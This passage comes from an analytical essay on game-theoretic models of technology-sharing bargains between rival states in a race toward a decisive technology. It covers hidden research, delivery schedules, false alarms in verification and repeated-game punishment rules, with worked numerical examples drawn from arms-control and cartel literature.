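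In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that invests in a weapons programme, which advances partly by chance, and a rival that has only imperfect information about the state's efforts and progress. Without a deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent, then attacks. Depending on when the programme advances and when the rival finds out, the result may be a surprise weapon, a crisis over a suspected advance, or a preventive war fought by mistake. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the model, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), also attributes the difficulty of making a deal to imperfect intelligence, because a state that could build the weapon in secret cannot credibly promise not to.

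In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that the two states can still make a deal, but only if costly conflict would occur without it. A deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the observer believes the programme is close to success. The observer enforces an early deal with sanctions and a late one with immediate conflict. Despite the harsher punishment, a late deal must be more generous, and a state that expects such an offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

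This result need not contradict the Goldilocks effect, by which a sharing bargain may work only at middling gaps, because Bas and Coe measure how near one programme is to success, while Stafford and Trager measure how far apart two rivals are. Bas and Coe also let the observer attack, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model can only race. Bas and Coe's result does suggest a danger that Stafford and Trager leave out. A laggard that expected better terms as it neared the decisive technology would have a reason to keep working and sign later.

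Nuclear weapons also differ from the decisive technology in a way that makes concessions easier to calculate. In their 2016 model, Bas and Coe prove that once the second state has the weapon, the first concedes just what the second could gain by fighting, and no war occurs. Bargaining continues on new terms. In Stafford and Trager's model, the decisive discovery ends the bargaining, and a laggard that cheats successfully gains τ and avoids κ permanently. An offer that would make secret research pointless must therefore be worth more to the laggard than its whole chance of winning, which neither side can know precisely.

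### Whether the laggard can and would resume racing

Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard can resume research in any period, at the same cost and with the same chance of discovery as before. A real laggard that closed its programme would lose staff, equipment and experience. In the worked example, the bargain fails if the laggard takes even one period to resume. A leader that withheld a unit at a gap of 2 would then do one period of research without competition, which would raise its payoff from withholding by about 4.4, more than its margin of 0.8 in favour of sharing. A period has no specified length in the model, but the decisive discovery takes 25 periods on average, so one period is a short time to rebuild a research programme.

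A laggard whose research teams disperse is in much the same position as Spaniel's state that expects to lose its nuclear option, though none of the nuclear models includes such dispersal. If the laggard foresaw the decay of its programme, it would have reason to refuse the bargain. One remedy is to keep the teams employed. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could permit research in related areas, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits civilian nuclear research, so long as it did not come too close to the decisive technology. But the same people and equipment could serve a secret programme, and the leader would find it harder to tell permitted from forbidden work.

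The laggard's threat binds the leader only if the laggard would rather resume racing than stay out. In the worked example it clearly would, since racing from a gap of 3 is worth about −8.2 to the laggard and staying out while receiving nothing is worth about −37.4. The expected loss from failures would have to rise from 0.25 to more than 2.4 per period before a very distant laggard preferred to stay out. But the example treats each failure as a limited loss. If a race could destroy both states, a laggard might prefer to let the leader win, and the leader could then stop sharing without consequence.

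Stafford and Trager note that third parties that want a race to be safer, such as charities or international bodies, may be unable to credibly threaten anything that puts safety at risk. A cautious laggard would have the same difficulty. The more plainly its government says that a race would be catastrophic, the less the leader has to fear from its threat to resume one.

The laggard's beliefs about the gap also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that an actor that learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which would remove the leader's reason to share. A leader could therefore gain by exaggerating its lead, and a laggard that saw little of the leader's research would struggle to detect the exaggeration. The leader's own willingness to race after it detects a breakout depends on how much time it has left.

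In Stafford and Trager's model, transferring technology preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing without increasing it, because the laggard is no faster at research than before. If the shared discoveries also made the laggard's researchers more productive, the leader would have more to fear from a broken bargain, and so more reason to keep sharing, but the laggard would also have more to gain from breaking it.

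Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, examines this drawback in the nuclear case. In his model, technical assistance, unlike other concessions, shortens the time a recipient would need to build a weapon, but it also shows the donor how proficient the recipient's scientists are. The donor can then adjust its other concessions, and sometimes finds this knowledge worth the bargaining power it gives up. Assistance can still cause proliferation. In a technology-sharing bargain, a leader could similarly learn something about a laggard's skill by watching what it does with a transfer, but this would not show whether the laggard is keeping its promise.

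### When a leader gains by transferring dual-use technology

A leader might also share technology without getting a promise in return. Economists study this with guns-versus-butter models, in which each country divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) applies one to dual-use technology, which makes a country better at producing both.

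In their model, a leader and a laggard have equal amounts of labour but different productivity, a₁ and a₂. The leader first decides whether to offer its technology. Both countries then choose how many guns to produce. With probability σ there is peace, and each consumes its own butter. Otherwise they fight over all the butter, and each gets a share equal to its share of the guns. If the laggard has enough resources, both countries produce the same quantity of guns:

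(1 − σ)(a₁ + a₂) / 4

The laggard produces butter only if its technology, a₂, exceeds a₁(1 − σ)/(3 + σ). Below that level, it puts any small improvement in its technology entirely into more guns, which makes the leader worse off. Above it, the laggard puts part of each improvement into butter, and the leader gains on balance because there is more butter to win in a conflict.

When conflict is certain (σ = 0) and the leader's productivity is set to 1, a full transfer to a laggard that can absorb the technology completely leaves the leader with a payoff of 0.5. Without a transfer, the leader's payoff is almost 1 when the laggard is extremely unproductive, falls to one third when the laggard's productivity is one third, and rises again as the laggard's productivity increases further. The leader therefore refuses a full transfer to a laggard less than one eighth as productive as itself and offers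 it to any other. If peace is as likely as conflict, the leader refuses only when the laggard is less than about one twentieth as productive. The leader is more likely to refuse a laggard that is bad at absorbing new technology.

A partial transfer can leave the leader worse off than sharing nothing or sharing everything. With σ = 0, a leader facing a laggard with productivity 0.2 gets 0.42 if it shares nothing and 0.5 if it shares everything, but only 0.35 if it raises the laggard to 0.3. A technology-sharing bargain is a partial transfer, so it could have the same effect between hostile and very unequal rivals.

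The effect of a concession also depends on its type. Camacho and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which a rich country gives resources to a poor one. Such a gift favours peace because it reduces what the poor country could gain by war, whereas a transfer of dual-use technology tends to make both countries arm more. If the technology improves only civilian production, however, the laggard arms less and the leader arms more. The leader is then always willing to share, but the laggard may refuse.

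Camacho and colleagues also tested their predictions on patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a proxy for conflict. Where there were sanctions, fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards when the technological distance was large or the laggard's capacity to absorb technology was small. The patents cover all kinds of technology, so the findings support the theory of dual-use transfers only indirectly.

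The model covers a single period, so the leader cannot reward restraint and the laggard cannot threaten to resume racing. As in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader is more willing to share with a close rival than with a distant one, but here the reason is that a close laggard will not put everything it receives into weapons, not that it might overtake the leader.

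## Numerical results: the bargain when one side cannot see the other

Stafford and Trager drop the assumption of perfect monitoring in two extensions of their baseline model. In Hidden Research, the laggard can do research in secret. In Hidden Discoveries, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything. The moves and payoffs otherwise stay the same.

Both results are numerical, and the paper's text does not prove either one in general. The formal models and numerical methods are in online appendices C.1 and C.2, which the PDF cites but does not include. Readers of the PDF therefore learn that the bargain holds for some parameter values and fails for others, but not how common each case is.

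### What secret research costs the laggard and what it can gain

Secret research costs the laggard 1 per period, the same as open research. It also risks an accident, which would harm both the laggard and the leader. The laggard's discoveries earn nothing until it decides to work openly, because Stafford and Trager assume that the leader would notice extensive use of knowledge it had not shared. If the research causes an accident before then, the leader infers that the laggard has been working in secret and ends the bargain.

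In return, the laggard gets a chance at the decisive technology while still receiving the leader's deliveries. This is a better gamble than an open race, in which a laggard with bad luck keeps falling further behind. A laggard that researches secretly still receives a unit each time the leader makes an ordinary discovery, so even with equally bad luck it never falls further behind than it was at the start.

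With the discovery rates of the worked example (ν = 0.4 and θ = 0.1), a laggard two units behind wins an open race 24 per cent of the time. This rises to 36 per cent if it works in secret until the end and no accident exposes it. Stafford and Trager do not give these percentages, which follow from the moves in their paper if a delivery adds nothing when the laggard has already discovered the same unit itself.

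Stafford and Trager find that, for some parameter values, the laggard gains from secret research. The leader foresees this and refuses to share, so a bargain that works under perfect monitoring never begins. For other values, the laggard does not gain from secret research, and the bargain can hold even though the leader cannot verify the laggard's restraint. Their two examples are when the decisive technology is many periods away and when failures are very likely or very damaging.

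The distance to the decisive discovery matters because the laggard pays for research now and wins the prize later, if at all. In the worked example, a payment due when somebody makes that discovery is worth 43 per cent of its face value today. The payment would be worth only 7 per cent if each discovery were ten times less likely to be decisive. Frequent failures also deter the laggard, because each one causes it a loss and reveals its programme.

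### A secret programme in the worked example

In the worked example, the bargain works under perfect monitoring only when the laggard is two units behind. At that gap, the bargain is worth −2.4 to the laggard and an open race is worth −4.7, so the laggard complies. Secret research gives the laggard a third option. It can keep taking deliveries while it works in secret until a discovery of its own cuts the gap to one unit, and then race openly.

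Racing from one unit behind is worth 1.7 to the laggard, and it can now use its secret unit, which is worth another 9. The total of 10.7 is 13.1 more than the bargain is worth. In any period, the chance that the laggard makes a discovery and the leader does not is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. After discounting, a period of secret research brings an expected gain of about 3.1, including a little income from discoveries that coincide with the leader's decisive one. It costs 1.25, of which 1 is for the research and 0.25 is for expected accidents.

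The laggard still risks exposure. If an accident reveals the programme before the laggard has narrowed the gap, the deliveries stop and the laggard must race from two or three units behind. The expected loss is about 4.1φ, where φ is the chance of an accident per period of research. Stafford and Trager fix only the product λφ for this example, so φ could take many values. Secret research benefits the laggard if 3.1 − 1.25 is more than 4.1φ, or equivalently if φ is below about 45 per cent.

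| Chance of an accident per period of secret research | Laggard's payoff from the secret plan | Better than the bargain (−2.4)? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | Yes |
| 20% | −0.1 | Yes |
| 40% | −2.0 | Yes |
| 50% | −2.7 | No |
| 100% | −4.7 | No |

When accidents are rare, the laggard can do even better by staying hidden longer, so the first rows understate the temptation. The laggard needs only one discovery that the leader does not match, which takes about four periods on average. If the chance of an accident is 5 per cent per period, the laggard will probably still be hidden when it makes that discovery.

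The same calculation applies to other sources of exposure. An intelligence service with a 50% chance of finding the programme in each period would also deter the laggard. That would be very fast detection, since the decisive discovery takes 25 periods on average. The worked example is therefore one of the cases in which hidden research destroys the bargain, unless accidents or spies expose it almost at once.

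### How small a secret programme the leader can tolerate

Stafford and Trager argue that the leader need not worry much about small-scale cheating. They think the chance to cheat a little could even help, because it might attract laggards that would otherwise refuse the bargain. They cannot test this in their model, because a state either does research at full cost or does none.

Suppose instead that a smaller programme costs less, makes discoveries less often and causes fewer accidents, all in proportion to its size. Small programmes are then as tempting as large ones, relative to their cost, but they harm the leader less. When the laggard in the worked example starts to race openly from one unit behind, the leader loses about 26. A hidden programme a tenth of the size of the leader's would cause this often enough to give the leader an expected loss of 5.5, far more than its margin of 0.8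 in favour of sharing. With a programme one hundredth of the size, the expected loss would be about 0.7, and the leader would still share, though only just.

In this example, cheating becomes large enough to upset the bargain at roughly 1 per cent of the leader's own effort. The threshold is this low partly because the leader's margin is thin, and with other parameters the leader could tolerate more cheating. Real research may also need a minimum size to achieve anything, in which case very small programmes would be harmless. But the visibility of large-scale cheating protects the leader only if every programme large enough to upset the bargain is also large enough to be seen.

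### When the laggard would not cheat even if nobody could catch it

Stafford and Trager add in a footnote that, for some parameter values, the laggard would stay out even if its secret work could not cause an accident and therefore could not be exposed by one.

A very distant laggard has almost no chance of winning, so it can gain only the income from the units it discovers. Let each unit yield α = 0.35 per period in total, and keep the other values of the worked example. If the leader shared nothing, a period of research would bring the laggard an expected 19 × 0.4 × 0.175 = 1.33, slightly more than the 1.25 it costs, so the laggard would do research.

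Under the bargain, many of the laggard's discoveries would duplicate the leader's deliveries. The laggard would gain an extra unit in only about a quarter of the periods when it did research, and its expected income would be at most 0.85. Since research costs 1 even without accidents, the laggard would not do any. The leader would rather share than risk accidents from a second programme, because α is below 2λφ = 0.5. This bargain does not require monitoring the laggard's research.

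The two examples differ mainly in the laggard's prospects. In the first, the laggard is close enough that a single lucky discovery makes an open race attractive. In the second, it is too far behind to win, and basic technology is only moderately profitable. The leader has most reason to fear a near rival, which is also the kind most likely to need monitoring.

### Hidden Discoveries and the fixed schedule

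In the second extension, the leader can see whether the laggard does research, but the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery. A promise to hand over an old unit after each new discovery is then useless, because the leader could always claim to have found nothing.

Competitors often have reason to conceal such progress. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model firms that make interim breakthroughs privately and choose whether to disclose them. They find that too large a reward for winning the race can discourage disclosure, as can strong legal protection for firms that used an invention before a rival claimed it. In the baseline model of the bargain, higher stakes make the leader more willing to share because it fears losing a race. If Kim and Poggi's result carries over to states, higher stakes would also give the leader more reason to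 hide what it has found.

Stafford and Trager therefore replace the promise with one that the laggard can check. The leader hands over one unit every K periods, however many discoveries it has made. If the leader misses a delivery or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends and the states follow whatever non-cooperative equilibrium exists, which may be a race.

Deliveries follow a regular schedule but discoveries do not, so the gap is no longer constant and grows or shrinks with the leader's luck. If several periods pass without a discovery, the leader may hand over its last exclusive unit and have nothing left when the next delivery is due. The laggard sees only that nothing has arrived. If it excused the missed delivery, a leader with plenty to share could make the same excuse, so the bargain ends even though both sides have kept their word.

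Stafford and Trager's numerical analysis suggests that an equilibrium of this kind exists if the chance of a discovery (ν) and the benefit of each discovery (α) are both in middle ranges, and each discovery is sufficiently unlikely to be decisive (a low θ). They state these ranges only in words.

The model's logic suggests why. If discoveries are rare, the leader soon runs out of units to deliver, and if they are very frequent, it may move so far ahead that it no longer fears a race. Deliveries are a weak incentive for the laggard when basic technology has little value, but the leader is reluctant to share it when its value is high. A low θ gives both sides a long series of future deliveries to protect.

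### How often bad luck ends the bargain

The chance of an accidental collapse depends heavily on K. In an example with an initial gap of 2, ν = 0.4 and θ = 0.1, the leader finds nothing in each period with probability 0.6, makes an ordinary discovery with probability 0.36, and makes the decisive discovery, which ends the game, with probability 0.04.

Let s be the probability that the gap, measured after deliveries, ever falls one unit below its present level before the decisive discovery. If the leader makes j ordinary discoveries in the next K periods and then delivers one unit, the gap changes by j − 1. It must then fall by another j units, which happens with probability s^j. Adding up the possibilities for j gives

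(0.6 + 0.36s)^K = s

and the smallest root of this equation is the probability required. A leader that starts two units ahead can make two deliveries without discovering anything. The bargain fails when the leader needs a third unit and has none, so the probability of an accidental collapse is s³.

| One unit every | s | Chance that bad luck ends the bargain | Gap after 25 periods with average luck |
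|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods (K = 2) | 0.769 | 45% | 0 |
| 3 periods (K = 3) | 0.430 | 8% | 4 |
| 4 periods (K = 4) | 0.207 | 0.9% | 6 |

None of these figures comes from Stafford and Trager, but anyone can check them by putting s back into the equation. The leader makes one discovery every 2.5 periods on average, so it cannot sustain a delivery every 2 periods, and nearly half of such bargains would collapse. It can almost always deliver every 4 periods, but the laggard then receives only about six units while the leader discovers ten.

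A larger initial lead makes accidental collapse less likely. If the leader starts five units ahead instead of two, the chance of such a collapse falls from 45 to 21 per cent for K = 2, and from 8 to 0.6 per cent for K = 3.

When bad luck ends the bargain, the two states race from level positions, and the leader is worse off than if it had raced at the outset. With the payoffs of the worked example, a level race is worth 12.9 to each state, whereas the leader could have expected 24.9 by racing when it was two units ahead. The laggard may also overestimate the leader's capability, because it does not know that the leader has run out of technology to share. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that an actor that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own, which makes disaster more likely than in a race where both sides know each other's capability.

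### Whether both sides would accept the schedule

The collapse probabilities depend only on the gap and the discovery rates, so they do not show that either state would agree to the schedule or keep to it. The other payoffs in the worked example allow a comparison of what each side would get.

| One unit every | Laggard's payoff from the schedule, starting two units behind | Would the laggard prefer it to racing (−4.7)? | Would the leader keep delivering? |
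|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 6.4 | Yes | No |
| 3 periods | −8.7 | No | Yes |
| 4 periods | −17.1 | No | Yes |

With K = 2, the arrangement is worth at most 27.7 to the leader, and making a delivery lowers its payoff by 9. That leaves at most 18.7, less than the 27.3 it would get by racing from three units ahead, so it stops delivering. With K = 3, the arrangement is worth up to 43.9 to the leader. After a delivery, it would still have more than the 30.5 it could get by racing against a laggard too far behind to catch up, so it keeps delivering whatever the gap. But the laggard now receives too little and prefers to race. Faster schedules fail for the same reason as K = 2, and slower ones for the same reason as K = 4.

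In the worked example, therefore, no fixed schedule of sharing one unit every K periods works when the laggard starts two units behind, although the bargain works there under perfect monitoring. Part of the difficulty is that the gap changes by chance under a fixed schedule, so the leader must be willing to share at every gap that might arise, rather than only at the one the bargain preserves under perfect monitoring.

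A slower schedule can help rivals that are further apart, because it requires less of the leader. With K = 3, a laggard that starts four units behind expects about −9.1 from the schedule and −10.2 from a race, so both sides would at first prefer the schedule. Under the original rule of one old unit for each new discovery, the leader would refuse to share at that gap. This comparison does not prove that the schedule is an equilibrium, because the laggard would have to keep preferring it in every later period as its estimate of the unseen gap changed.

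### How much monitoring remains

Stafford and Trager call the two extensions a strong test of technology sharing because monitoring in each is "non-existent for one of the players". But each extension hides only one step.

In Hidden Discoveries, the laggard can in effect monitor compliance perfectly, because the leader has promised only to deliver one unit by a certain date. However, the laggard does not know why a delivery was missed, which creates the risk of a race that nobody wanted. The extension therefore shows that a promise about visible deliveries can sometimes replace a promise about hidden progress. This is useful, but it does not show that rivals can cooperate without information.

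In Hidden Research, whether the bargain holds may depend on the accidents that the leader can still see. In the worked example, the secret plan is worth at least 3.5 to the laggard if accidents never expose it and −4.7 if they expose it at once. Stafford and Trager also assume that the leader attributes an accident in the laggard's programme correctly. A real leader would have accidents of its own and might struggle to tell whether an accident abroad came from forbidden research or from technology it had shared. The leader would also learn if the laggard made the decisive discovery first, but by then the race would be over and it could not respond.

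In the model, delivered units are always genuine. This assumption matters most in Hidden Discoveries, where a leader that has run out of units faces an immediate race if it delivers nothing. That leader would have a strong incentive to deliver something worthless or to present a minor variation of an earlier unit as new. If the laggard could not judge what it received, an on-time delivery would no longer show that the leader had complied.

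Stafford and Trager never combine the two monitoring problems. In Hidden Research, the laggard can see the leader's discoveries, and in Hidden Discoveries, the leader can see the laggard's research. Rivals that guard their laboratories would face both problems, and the remedy for one could worsen the other. A slow schedule keeps an honest leader from running out of discoveries to share, but it would probably also make secret research more attractive to the laggard. The laggard would have less to lose if caught, and fewer of its own discoveries would duplicate what the leader delivers.

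We can also learn little from the extensions about agreements in which neither side shares technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses a game in which two countries pause together, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to prevent such cheating would cost neither country more than the pause is worth to it. When a laggard complies without monitoring in Stafford and Trager's model, it does so because its own research would add too little to the technology it already receives. A mutual pause without technology deliveries gives neither country this reason to comply.

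Stafford and Trager concede that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, and they expect the need to vary with how much risk a state can bear. In the nuclear case, minor powers protected by a nuclear-armed ally gave up technology on terms that the major powers would not have accepted for themselves. Stafford and Trager leave open how verifiable an agreement has to be and call this an important topic for future research.

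## Repeated-game theory: unreliable signals and false alarms

If an honest leader on a fixed delivery schedule runs out of technology to share, it will miss a delivery. This is a false alarm, because it signals cheating when nobody has cheated. Most evidence about a rival's research can mislead in the same way. Repeated-game theory shows how unreliable the evidence can be before an agreement breaks down, and how the parties should respond to evidence that may be wrong.

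### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose two rivals agree on restraint and decide in every period whether to keep to it. Mutual restraint is worth 1 per period to each, and a race is worth 0. A party that cheats while the other complies gets 1.5 in that period, so the one-time gain from cheating is g = 0.5. The discount factor δ is 0.95. At the end of each period an alarm may sound, and both parties hear it. It sounds with probability p if somebody cheated and with probability q if nobody did. These payoffs are illustrative, and the calculations based on them do not come from a published source.

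If the first alarm starts a permanent race, the agreement is worth V to each party, where

V = 1 + δ(1 − q)V, so V = 1 / [1 − δ(1 − q)]

A party that cheats once raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. Restraint is self-enforcing if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ δ(p − q)V

Substituting for V gives the lowest detection rate that deters cheating:

p ≥ (1 + g)q + g(1 − δ)/δ

Without false alarms, V is 20 and p needs to be only about 2.6 per cent to deter cheating, because a cheat risks a future worth 19 for a gain of 0.5. If q is 5 per cent, cheating can still be deterred, but p must be about 10 per cent, and the agreement's value falls by nearly half, from 20 to 10.3. Even if nobody cheats, such an agreement has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25 periods.

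Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The condition reflects this by multiplying p − q by what the cheat stands to lose.

It also shows why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, recalls a scale that the American defence secretary Harold Brown described in 1979. Intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in monitoring that would detect at least 90 per cent of violations, and "very low" confidence in monitoring that would detect less than 10 per cent. In the example, monitoring in the lowest category can deter cheating if it never gives a false alarm. But a government that declared a violation every time would detect every violation, and its agreements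 would collapse at once. Patience does not solve this problem, because p must be more than 1.5 times q however close δ is to 1.

### Temporary punishment

A permanent race is a harsh response to evidence that may be wrong. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information*, studied a cartel with the same problem. Its members have promised to limit their output but cannot see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member cheats but also if demand is weak. The cartel can survive if its members respond to any price below an agreed trigger by competing for a fixed number of periods and then returning to restraint.

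Applied to the example, the rule is that an alarm starts a race of T periods. The agreement's value and the condition for restraint become

V = 1 / {1 − δ[1 − q(1 − δ^T)]}

g ≤ δ(p − q)(1 − δ^T)V

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the length of the race has these effects:

| Length of the race after an alarm | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
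| 1 period | 60.1% | 19.1 |
| 2 periods | 34.5% | 18.3 |
| 5 periods | 19.1% | 16.5 |
| 10 periods | 14.1% | 14.5 |
| Permanent | 10.1% | 10.3 |

If monitoring detects half of all violations, a one-period race is too short to deter cheating, but a two-period race deters it and preserves a value of 18.3. The parties should therefore choose the shortest punishment that still deters cheating. Better monitoring lets them shorten it, while a permanent punishment makes sense only if detection is poor or false alarms are very rare.

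As long as the condition holds, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false and both parties know it. They race anyway, because otherwise each would gain by cheating. But at the start of a two-period race, the agreement is worth 16.5 to each party, and they could raise that to 18.3 by agreeing to ignore the alarm. If they always did so, the threat of a race would no longer deter cheating. This equilibrium analysis leaves open whether governments would carry out a punishment that both consider undeserved. Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond to unreliable signals.

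### What public signals can support

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, worked out the best symmetric agreement that a cartel of Green and Porter's kind can sustain. After each price, the firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one, from which they can later return to the best. Milder punishments over a wider range of prices would generally do worse, because the additional prices would distinguish less well between cheating and bad luck.

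For the same reason, severe punishment for strong evidence is better than mild punishment for weak evidence. Suppose the parties in the example race only when the evidence is much stronger, which happens in 12 per cent of periods with cheating and 0.5 per cent of periods without. They detect far fewer violations and need a race of six periods instead of two, but they race so seldom that the value of the agreement rises from 18.3 to 19.5.

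In later work, the same three economists described any such agreement by what the parties do today and the value of the future they promise each other after each possible signal. Each promised future must itself be achievable through a self-enforcing agreement. In the two-period example, the promised future is worth 18.3 after a quiet period and 16.5 after an alarm, and this difference deters cheating.

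When an alarm leads to punishment of both parties, some of this loss is unavoidable. With p at 50 per cent and q at 5 per cent, no symmetric agreement in the example can deliver more than 94 per cent of the value of permanent restraint, however patient the parties are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that patient players can often avoid the loss if public signals indicate who cheated. The signals need not be conclusive, but one player's cheating must affect them differently from another's. The agreement can then shift benefits from the suspect to the other player instead of destroying those benefits. Under these conditions, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone.

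The leader in a technology-sharing bargain could use this kind of punishment by delaying a delivery after suspicious evidence about the laggard. The delay would waste nothing, since deliveries only move income between the two. But in Stafford and Trager's worked example, the laggard loses only 0.45 for each period of delay, while a period of secret research brings it a net gain of about 1.9 before any punishment. Even if detection were certain, the delay would have to last more than four periods to outweigh that gain. By then the leader would probably have made more discoveries and would owe more units than it was willing to hand over.

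### When each side sees different signals

So far, both governments have seen the same alarms. If each relies on its own intelligence service, one may see evidence of cheating when the other sees none. Suppose neither government cheats, and each service independently gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. Exactly one government will then see an alarm in 9.5 per cent of periods.

A government that receives a private alarm should conclude that it is false, because it expected its rival to comply. It also knows that the rival has probably seen nothing and will continue to cooperate, so a punishment would look to the rival like an unprovoked violation. The government therefore does better to ignore the alarm. But if both governments reason this way, neither has to fear punishment for cheating, and restraint is no longer self-enforcing. A shared alarm avoids this problem because each government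 knows when the other is about to race.

In 1998, Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima showed that players can often restore cooperation by announcing their private signals to each other, but the agreement must give them a reason to report honestly. Governments have another reason to stay silent, since an accusation may reveal how they obtained the evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union had a confidential forum for such exchanges, the Standing Consultative Commission. O'Neill lists a breach of its confidentiality among the Soviet complaints about American conduct.

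The same evidence may give the two sides different signals. O'Neill derives the probability that the other side has cheated from the strength of the evidence and the observer's earlier belief about its rival. A distrustful government can therefore infer cheating from a report that a trusting government dismisses, and both may be reasoning correctly. O'Neill compared the Reagan administration's list of twelve alleged Soviet violations with a reply by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control. In six cases, the administration and the association disagreed mainly about the facts, such as whether the Soviet Union had exceeded a limit on underground nuclear tests.

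### Tacit bargaining with a misread rival

Trigger strategies also assume that each party knows the rule the other is following, but rivals may have to infer it. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, listed four sources of uncertainty in arms races: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, and problems of control. Problems of control can lead to an alarm that correctly detects a violation the government did not intend, for example if a military laboratory disobeys orders. Punishment does little to deter such violations.

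Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated rivals that bargain tacitly, trying to influence each other's policies through their weapons programmes instead of through diplomacy. The rival follows one of three strategies, and the state does not know which. The rival may match the state's last change in arms, continue its build-up whatever the state does, or answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies for the state and mapped which was best for each set of beliefs about the rival.

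Suppose both states add 10 missiles a year and one of them cuts its increase to 4. A cautious rival would add 7 the next year, halfway between its own last increase and the other's. If the first state kept adding 4 a year, the rival would add 5.5 on average in the following year and 4.75 in the year after that. Caution limits the rival's loss if it has misread the gesture, but the first state has to show restraint for several years before the rival fully responds.

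Downs and Rocke also built a bias into the simulation, based on historical war scares and psychological research into how people misjudge opponents. They noted that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. A bias does more damage than random error of the same size because it does not average out over time. A government that consistently sees more arming than there is will mistake its rival's restraint for cheating in every period.

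A state can also begin tacit bargaining with a reversible action. Downs and Rocke cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily withdraw half its nuclear forces from readiness, invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the change permanent only if it did. The leader in a technology race could make a similar first move by pausing research, but not by sharing a discovery, which it could not take back.

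Their later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), applies the idea to maintaining treaties. The idea suits a sharing bargain, in which the parties would do much of their daily bargaining by making, delaying or reducing deliveries.

### Whether better verification always reduces cheating

In the repeated game above, nobody cheats as long as the condition holds, so better monitoring shortens the races without reducing cheating. In models where some cheating occurs in equilibrium, the effect of better monitoring is less obvious.

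Wittman's *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989) derived several "paradoxes of information", including that governments use a verification technology less often the better it is. A simple inspection game, not taken from Wittman, shows how this can happen. A side that cheats gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation and loses 4 if caught, so it is indifferent between cheating and complying when its chance of being caught is 20 per cent. To produce that chance, the inspector must inspect 40 per cent of the time if an inspection finds half of all violations, but only 25 per cent of the time if it finds 80 per cent. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and detecting a violation raises it by 10. The inspector is therefore indifferent about inspecting when the other side cheats 20 per cent of the time with the weaker technology and 12.5 per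 cent with the better one, so cheating falls even though the inspector inspects less.

O'Neill shows that better verification can also increase cheating. In his model, an observer sees an imperfect indicator and decides whether to accuse another government, without knowing how much that government would gain from undetected cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) also treats the other side's payoffs as unknown to the observer. This seems right for technology races, where neither side can be sure how much the other values the decisive technology. O'Neill compares two pairs of indicators. In each pair, the second indicator is better because it reads "guilty" more often when there is a violation and less often when there is none.

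| | First pair: original | First pair: improved | Second pair: original | Second pair: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% | 44% | 46% |
| Reads "guilty" without a violation | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Observer accuses a guilty government | 32% | 47% | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| Observer accuses an innocent government | 22% | 6% | 23.8% | 10.3% |
| Other government cheats | 53% | 12% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

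In the first pair, the improvement cuts cheating from 53 to 12 per cent but also makes a "guilty" reading less conclusive. After such a reading, the observer puts the chance of a violation at 63 per cent with the original indicator and only 50 per cent with the improved one, because it knows that the other government would now rarely dare to cheat. O'Neill uses this result to argue against American officials of the 1980s who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence, since uncertainty after an alarm can be a sign that verification deters well.

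In the second pair, improving the indicator slightly increases cheating. The figures imply an observer that considers a missed violation about ten times as bad as a false accusation. With the original indicator, it fears missing a violation so much that it accuses about 5 per cent of the time even after an "innocent" reading. These accusations are crude, but they catch some cheats. The improved indicator lets the observer be more careful, so it almost stops making accusations after "innocent" readings. The other government anticipates this and cheats a little more often.

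Better verification can therefore increase cheating. The increase in this example is small, and it occurs because the observer uses the improvement mainly to avoid false accusations. If the observer could commit to a threshold in advance, it could make fewer false accusations without lowering its chance of catching a cheat. O'Neill doubts that governments can make such commitments, because keeping them would mean accusing a rival they believed innocent.

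These models also omit the risk that inspection will expose secrets. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, argues that better analysis of monitoring data in AI agreements would increase this risk even as it detected more violations. If p rises in this way, V may fall because the inspected side values the agreement less.

### Where the theory fits technology races badly

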